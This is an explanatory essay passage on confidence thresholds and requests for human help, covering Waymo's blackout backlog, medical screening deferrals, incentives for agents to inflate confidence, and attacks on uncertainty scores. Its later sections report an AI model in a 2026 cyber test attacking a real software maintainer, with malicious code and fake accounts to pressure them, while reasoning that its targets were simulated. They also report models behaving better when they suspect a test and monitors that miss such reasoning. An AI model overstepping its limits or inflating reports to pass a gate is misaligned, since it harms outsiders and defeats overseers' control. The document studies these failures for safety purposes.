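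According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above usual and staff fell behind, leaving some cars waiting at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

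In the affected area, Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some had other causes, such as congestion.

SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, reported on a hearing that city supervisors held in March. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. (SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars.)

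Waymo says its cars correctly recognised the vast majority of the dark signals. If so, many of the requests were unnecessary. The company says it introduced the confirmation check as a precaution when its service was new and had far fewer cars.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose 800 self-driving cars each reach an unlit traffic light every two minutes, making 400 crossings a minute, and staff can answer 40 requests for help a minute. If 5% of crossings prompt a request, 20 arrive each minute and staff can keep up. If 20% do, 80 arrive each minute and the backlog at first grows by 40 a minute.

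The backlog grows more slowly as more cars stop, because waiting cars do not reach new signals. When 400 cars are waiting, the other 400 make 200 crossings a minute and send 40 requests, as many as staff can answer. The backlog then stays at 400, and each car waits ten minutes. Half the fleet is standing at junctions, even though the cars need no help with 80% of crossings and the staff are working at full speed.

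The delays can get worse in traffic, where one waiting car can block another. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith describes some robotaxis doing this in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival may clear a car that still cannot move because the car in front is waiting. Smith suspected that companies' poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could add to the delays, but he had no inside knowledge of Waymo's system.

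Remote staffing is affordable because cars usually need help at different times. If each of 800 cars needs help 2% of the time, independently of the rest, about 16 need it at any moment and more than 30 almost never do, so a team that can help 30 cars at once is enough. But suppose the cars need help only when fog covers the whole city, which happens 2% of the time. The average is still 16, but in fog all 800 need help and the same team can serve fewer than 4% of them.

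A gate makes such surges more likely when every car has the same sensors, software and threshold. Fog that lowers one car's confidence below the threshold will do the same to nearby cars. Level 3 cars avoid the shared queue because each has its own driver, though that driver may be slow to respond. A robotaxi company has to staff for the worst hour rather than the average one, or have a way to reduce requests when that hour comes.

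### Critics and changes

Waymo blames the backlog of requests, although several experts at first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to remote staff, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported. The safety researcher Philip Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault (Fortune, 2025). That fits Waymo's timeline, in which almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend service.

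Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that two months earlier, the law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author had proposed that regulators make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies. A simulation could reveal a staff shortage that goes unnoticed on a normal day because requests are spread out.

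Smith also questioned whether cars that wait in a live traffic lane should count as Level 4, and wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to exclude stops that are too dangerous.

Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. This works because the requests are all much the same, so one person who confirms that a district has lost power can in effect answer requests from hundreds of cars at once, although a mistake would affect all of them. At the March hearing, the company said it had set up a system to prioritise urgent problems.

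Fewer requests also mean fewer human checks. Whether that is safe depends on how often staff used to tell a car not to cross, which Waymo's filing does not include. If staff almost always approved the crossing, their checks added delay and prevented few errors.

Outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo now has enough staff. In January its representative refused to tell the state regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company released its count of stops three weeks later, but at the March hearing it declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. Waymo argues in its filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the regulator needs to address in its new rules.

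### Robots that ask for help

Some researchers have built requests for help into the system from the start. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan their actions. The model proposes several possible next steps, and conformal prediction keeps those that are plausible at a chosen error rate. The robot carries out the step if only one remains, and asks a person for help if more than one does.

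If someone tells a kitchen robot to put the cup in the dishwasher and there are two cups on the table, both remain as options, so the robot asks which one. The method aims to keep the set of options as small as the error rate allows, so the robot asks no more often than necessary.

KnowNo mainly tests whether the instruction and the plan are clear, rather than how well the robot perceives. If the camera misses the second cup, the robot may be left with only one option and pick up the first cup without asking. Keller and colleagues' later uncertainty score comes closer to testing perception, because they tried it with changed camera views.

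### Eye screening in Thailand

An eye-screening system that Google Health tried in 11 clinics in Thailand tested its input directly and refused to judge images that were too poor. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. Nurses previously sent the photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait up to ten weeks for a result. The software could in principle give one in under ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses who used the software.

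MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that Google's system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. As in the blackout, many deferrals had the same cause, because poor light in a room was likely to affect every photograph taken there. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or time off work. Some nurses wasted time retaking or editing photographs.

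The specialists' time was also scarce. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and wanted to screen 60% of those people each year. If a fifth of the 2.7 million people screened needed an appointment because of a poor photograph, each specialist would see 2,700 extra patients a year, or about 11 every working day. A brighter lamp in each clinic might prevent more of these appointments than a better model would.

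Nurses believed that some of the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes. They may have been right, but that does not prove the software could have judged a blurred photograph reliably. To find out whether the quality threshold was too strict, researchers would have to run the software on the rejected images and compare its error rate with that on the accepted ones.

A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. As a safety measure, specialists checked every image, including those the software had accepted. This takes more of their time than checking only deferred cases, but it can reveal confident mistakes that a deferral rule would miss. The software was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease. Clinics referred 31.5% of patients, but this figure includes referrals for disease,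 poor eyesight and unusable images, so it does not show how often image quality alone caused a referral.

### Scores that decide how many doctors look

Another kind of deferral, tested in breast-cancer screening, sets how many radiologists read each scan. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, software gave each mammogram in one group a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Screening with the software found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings.

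The trial does not show how much of the benefit came from sending scans to different numbers of readers. Radiologists also saw the software's scores and its marks on suspicious areas, which may have helped them find more cancers.

The score sorts scans by how likely they are to show cancer, not by how reliably the software has read them. If dense tissue hides a tumour, the scan may get a low score and only one reader, even though it is among those where a second opinion would help most. Screening programmes can check for this by counting the cancers that appear between screenings. An image-quality test like the one in Thailand would send some of these scans to a second reader, if the software can detect that the tissue is hiding something.

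## Inflated, suppressed and manipulated confidence

A confidence score can be wrong because someone gains from the error. Training can lead a system to overstate its confidence, and outsiders can raise or lower the score by tampering with the system's inputs. The company that runs the system can also adjust the score or the threshold to suit itself.

### A reward for winning approval

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that edits software, must report how likely each change is to work, and may go ahead without asking only if it reports at least 90%. Its developers reward it for accurate reports but also for finished tasks, and it can finish a task alone only if the gate approves. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse this combination. An agent whose true chance of success is p, and which reports r, receives

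V = w_C · S(r, p) + w_A · q(r) · R.

Here q(r) is the probability of approval after a report of r, R is the reward for the task, and w_C and w_A are the weights on accurate reporting and on approval. S is a proper scoring rule, so on its own it is highest when the agent reports its true chance of success. The paper mostly uses the Brier score, which for this purpose equals −(r − p)².

Let w_C and R both be 1 and w_A be 0.1. An agent with a 70% chance of success scores 0 if it reports 70%, since it loses nothing for accuracy and gets no approval. If it reports 90%, it loses 0.2² = 0.04 and gains 0.1, so it comes out 0.06 ahead. With a sharp threshold r_min, overstating pays whenever

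w_A R > w_C (r_min − p)².

| True chance of success | Penalty for reporting 90% | Reward for approval | Most profitable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.0025 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 70% | 0.04 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 60% | 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.1 | 50% |

The break-even point is about 58%, so a gate set at 90% approves any task with a better chance than that.

An overseer who knows the weights can correct for this by raising the threshold. To admit only tasks with a chance of at least p_min, the threshold should be p_min + √(w_A R / w_C). With the weights above, a 60% standard needs a threshold of about 92%, but a 90% standard would need 122%, which is impossible. The correction works only when w_A R / w_C is at most (1 − p_min)², so for a 90% standard approval may count for at most a hundredth as much as accuracy. For a robot that should cross only if its chance of error is below 1 in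 10,000, approval may count for at most 1/100,000,000 as much as accuracy.

Strict standards are this fragile because the Brier score barely penalizes small exaggerations near certainty. An agent that has a 99.9% chance of success but reports 99.99% loses less than a millionth of a point on average. Under a logarithmic score, another proper rule, it would lose about 0.0014, more than a thousand times as much.

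Overseers can detect exaggerated confidence by comparing reports with outcomes, but small exaggerations take a long time to find because the number of outcomes needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration. Lovén and colleagues use a formula by which about 150 outcomes are enough to detect an overstatement of 20 percentage points, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss. At the same error rates, detecting an overstatement of 5 points takes about 2,400 outcomes, and detecting one of 1 point takes about 60,000.

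### Three aims that conflict

The theorem in the paper's title shows that if the most useful action sometimes has a chance of success below the threshold, no agent can always choose the most useful action, report that action's true chance of success and win approval, because the gate will reject an honest report. The agent can tell the truth and ask permission, overstate its confidence and act alone, or choose an easier action that it can honestly report as safe. A coding agent might do the last of these by patching one function when the user needed a redesign.

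That much follows almost from the definitions, and an overseer loses little if an honest agent sometimes fails to win approval, since a gate that approves everything is useless. Rewarding approval also lets an agent gain by reporting dishonestly, which matters more for gating. With the raised threshold, the gate can still pass only the right tasks, even though agents just above the overseer's standard exaggerate. This works only if the overseer knows the weights and every task carries the same reward. If some tasks are worth more, the agent will exaggerate more for those, and a single threshold may not sort them correctly.

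The analysis also assumes that the agent knows its exact chance of success. Real agents don't, but Lovén and colleagues argue that training can have the same effect without that knowledge. They prove this for the Brier score when an agent's reports vary randomly and symmetrically around an average. On tasks below the threshold, a common training method then pushes that average above the honest value. The argument doesn't apply to a pedestrian detector trained only on labelled images, because its training doesn't reward approval. The reward could return if the detector's maker tried many versions and kept the one that completed the most trips without help.

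In the theorem, a calibrated agent reports the correct chance of success for each task, which is stricter than the usual test of calibration. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 95% chance of success and half have 75%. If it reports 85% every time, it passes the usual test, because it succeeds on about 85% of tasks overall. But if the approval threshold is 80%, every task gets approved, including those with a 75% chance of success.

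### Measurements on language models

Developers usually train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, without scoring calibration. Raters tend to prefer confident answers, so this training does not penalize exaggerated confidence. Lovén and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that it makes a model's confidence less accurate.

A bonus for acting can also weaken the effect of penalties for wrong answers. Under the scoring rule from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a bonus of 1 point for every answer, right or wrong, would lower the break-even chance of being right from 95% to 90%.

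Lovén and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, 100 tasks in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. They collected up to 32 answers to each task and kept the one with the highest payoff. When only accurate confidence counted, choosing among 32 answers cut the average squared gap between confidence and outcome from 0.55 to 0.27. Making approval count four times as much as accuracy widened the gap by 41%. With a 70% threshold, 66% of the chosen answers to hard tasks had a confidence between 70 and 80%, compared with 19% when the researchers took a single answer. Two other open models showed the same pattern.

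These results concern selection rather than learning. The selection rule included the approval bonus and used the correct answers, so the pile-up just above the threshold is largely a result of the design. The confidence figures came from the probabilities the model gave to the words in its answers. The researchers had first asked the model to state its confidence, but they abandoned that method because the stated figures were unusable, so a gate could not have relied on them either.

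### Separating the report from the reward

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies: an overseer can fix in advance which actions the agent may take alone in which situations, and send everything else to a more capable person or system. Fixing the actions in advance resembles defining an operational design domain (ODD). The hard tasks still get done if whoever receives them is competent and available, but during the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's remote staff could not keep up. The agent would still gain by breaking the rules, so the overseer also needs a way to stop it. The paper assumes the overseer has one but does not provide it.

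Alternatively, a second model, called a critic, can report confidence and be rewarded only for accuracy, which removes the incentive to exaggerate. But the critic needs as much information as the acting agent about the chance of success, and the tasks it rejects go undone unless somebody else takes them on. The share of tasks it wrongly lets through grows in proportion to the noise in its estimates. Developers could also accidentally restore the incentive to exaggerate by choosing critics according to how much work gets done.

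### False confidence and forced stops

People outside the company can distort a system's confidence in either direction. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes overconfidence attacks, which raise confidence higher than it should be, from underconfidence attacks, which lower it so far that other software or human operators disregard the system's output. An overconfidence attack could send the robot at the kerb into traffic, while an underconfidence attack would keep it waiting even when the street is empty.

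An attacker can distort a model's confidence without changing its answers. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) describes small changes to images that do this. The attack raised the error rate of SelectiveNet, a network that learns which inputs to decline, from 0.67% to about 8% on the images it accepted. Because the answers stay the same, an accuracy test would not reveal the attack, but the damage is also limited. If a model is wrong on 7% of inputs and accepts 70% of all inputs, an attacker can at worst get every error accepted, which gives an error rate of 10% on the accepted inputs.

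The researchers had full knowledge of the network and could alter the image directly. An attacker at the roadside usually has neither advantage, so the test is better evidence of how fragile the scores are than of how often such attacks will succeed on a street.

Defences are at an early stage. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) found only one earlier paper that proposed a defence. A common defence against altered images is to include them in training, but *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) warns that this can make a model's answers more accurate under attack while making its confidence a less reliable guide to which answers are wrong. More of the answers it accepts may then be wrong. The paper's method trains a network to find similar evidence in the original and altered versions of an image, so that an attack changes its confidence less.

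Forcing a system to stop can take much less skill. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco showed that a robotaxi would stop if they put a traffic cone on its bonnet, and wouldn't move until somebody removed the cone. They spread the idea online to protest against the expansion of Waymo's and Cruise's services. They could place a cone in seconds without access to the software, but the company had to find someone to take it off.

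The cars' response was reasonable, since an unexpected object on a car can block sensors or mean that something has gone wrong. Software that ignored cones on the bonnet would annoy fewer passengers, but if it ignored other obstructions too, the car might drive on with snow over its cameras. Stopping also carries risks when the car is in a live lane or many cars need help at once.

A stricter threshold makes it harder for an attacker to cause a wrong crossing but easier to cause a needless wait. Suppose the robot's score is 0.95 for a safe crossing and 0.60 for a dangerous one. With a threshold of 0.70, the attacker has to raise the dangerous crossing's score by 0.10 to cause a wrong crossing, or lower the safe crossing's score by just over 0.25 to cause a needless wait. With a threshold of 0.90, the required changes are 0.30 and just over 0.05.

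### Thresholds and refusals that suit the operator

A company that sets its own threshold has reason to weigh errors by their cost to itself. Suppose one wrong crossing does as much harm as 10,000 needless waits, but the company bears the full cost of waiting and only a tenth of the harm from collisions. Its most profitable rule is to cross whenever the chance of error is below 1 in 1,000, ten times the level that would be best for everyone. The company can follow this rule without manipulating any confidence scores, so a regulator would have to examine the threshold itself and the error rate among the robots' crossings. Making the company pay for all of the harm would remove its reason to set the threshold too low.

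A company can also benefit from making its model seem less confident than it is. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) considers a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants but avoids openly denying them because that might attract a regulator's attention. The lender can instead label them "uncertain" and blame low model confidence. The paper presents a training method, Mirage, that lowers a model's confidence for any group the lender chooses while leaving its predictions unchanged.

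Suppose an unmanipulated model gives an applicant a 95% chance of repaying, and the lender makes no decision when the model's confidence is below 80%. Mirage could lower the figure to 60%. The model still predicts that the applicant will repay, so it scores just as well in an accuracy audit, but the applicant gets no loan. A robotaxi company could in principle use the same trick to avoid a district it would rather not serve, and describe the refusals as a safety measure.

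An auditor can detect this by checking calibration. If the model is right for 95% of the people to whom it assigns 60% confidence, somebody may have suppressed the scores. *Confidential Guardian* checks calibration on a reference dataset and adds a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender show that the scores came from the model in service without revealing the model. Without this proof, the lender could show the auditor one model and use another. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) also covers this audit and describes the audit's purpose as ensuring that abstentions reflect genuine uncertainty.

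The reference data must include enough of the people whom the lender has targeted. If they make up 1% of it, a gap of 35 percentage points among them adds only 0.35 points to the average gap, which an auditor could easily overlook. The audit also can't detect genuine uncertainty that a company has caused deliberately. If a company never collects data in a poor district, its model's low confidence there will be justified. Even if the scores haven't been manipulated, a company can apply a higher threshold to some people than to others, so auditors need records of the decisions as well as the scores.

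### Recognising harm and acting anyway

Gating assumes that actions are dangerous because the system has a wrong picture of the world. But a system may recognise that its action would harm someone and still go ahead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, may have seen this happen in July 2026 while testing Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

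In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It had described the people it was targeting as simulated. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools to find out whether better information would have stopped the model. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to that summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, and separately asked it whether an attack would be within the rules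 and whether it would hurt anyone.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs in which it only made preparations. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. The instruction worked far better than the clarifications, but one that fails 12% of the time is a weak safeguard against serious harm.

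A model's answers to a separate question may not match what it concludes during a task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking they were simulated. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep one. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all favouring the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Mythos 5 also answered "simulated" more often as the task progressed, without new evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic, investigating other incidents, also found the model's reasoning biased towards treating its targets as simulated.

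These findings suggest that the task distorted the model's judgement, which would be an error of perception in the broad sense that includes inference. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that reaches convenient conclusions, much as rewarding a model for approval favours inflated reports, but they had no access to the training process. Either way, giving the model correct information was not enough.

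Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were simply asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap between their answers and behaviour was clear in only three, including Mythos 5. One newer model, Opus 5.5, did not attack in the replay.

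The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and the six other models in 8% or fewer. Anthropic's later models did much better, but they also suspected more often that their conduct was being tested, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results from its tools were fabricated.

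### Limits outside the model

A firewall that blocks connections to any address outside an exercise works whatever the model believes about the maintainer. AISI draws this lesson for its own test environments, which it says "must prevent models from causing harm regardless of whether they behave as expected". On a delivery robot, a separate motor controller could keep the speed below a fixed limit no matter how high the confidence score rose.

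Monitoring is also more dependable when it uses signals that the model doesn't produce. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered the July incident through unusual data transfers out of its research systems. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning might have missed it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged one of the company's incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

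The replay offers some support for a separate critic. Suppose a gate had sent Mythos 5 a question about harm in a fresh conversation and blocked the action if the answer was yes. It would have stopped many of the attacks when there were enough clarifications. With fewer than about four clarifications, which is closer to the real incident, the answer was usually wrong, and the gate would have let the attack through.

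Outside limits also prevent useful work. AISI had left internet access on because it wanted to measure what models can do under permissive conditions, which tests on a sealed network can't fully measure. A coding agent that can reach only approved sites may be unable to download a library it needs. If 2% of its tasks require a site that isn't on the list, somebody must review those tasks or let them fail. A fixed speed limit on a car can stop it from accelerating out of a lorry's path.

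The barriers can also fail. In four other incidents, which Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, its models were supposed to be working in a simulation and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Engineers therefore have to test the barrier directly, for example by trying to reach an outside address before each run, and cut the connection if they succeed.
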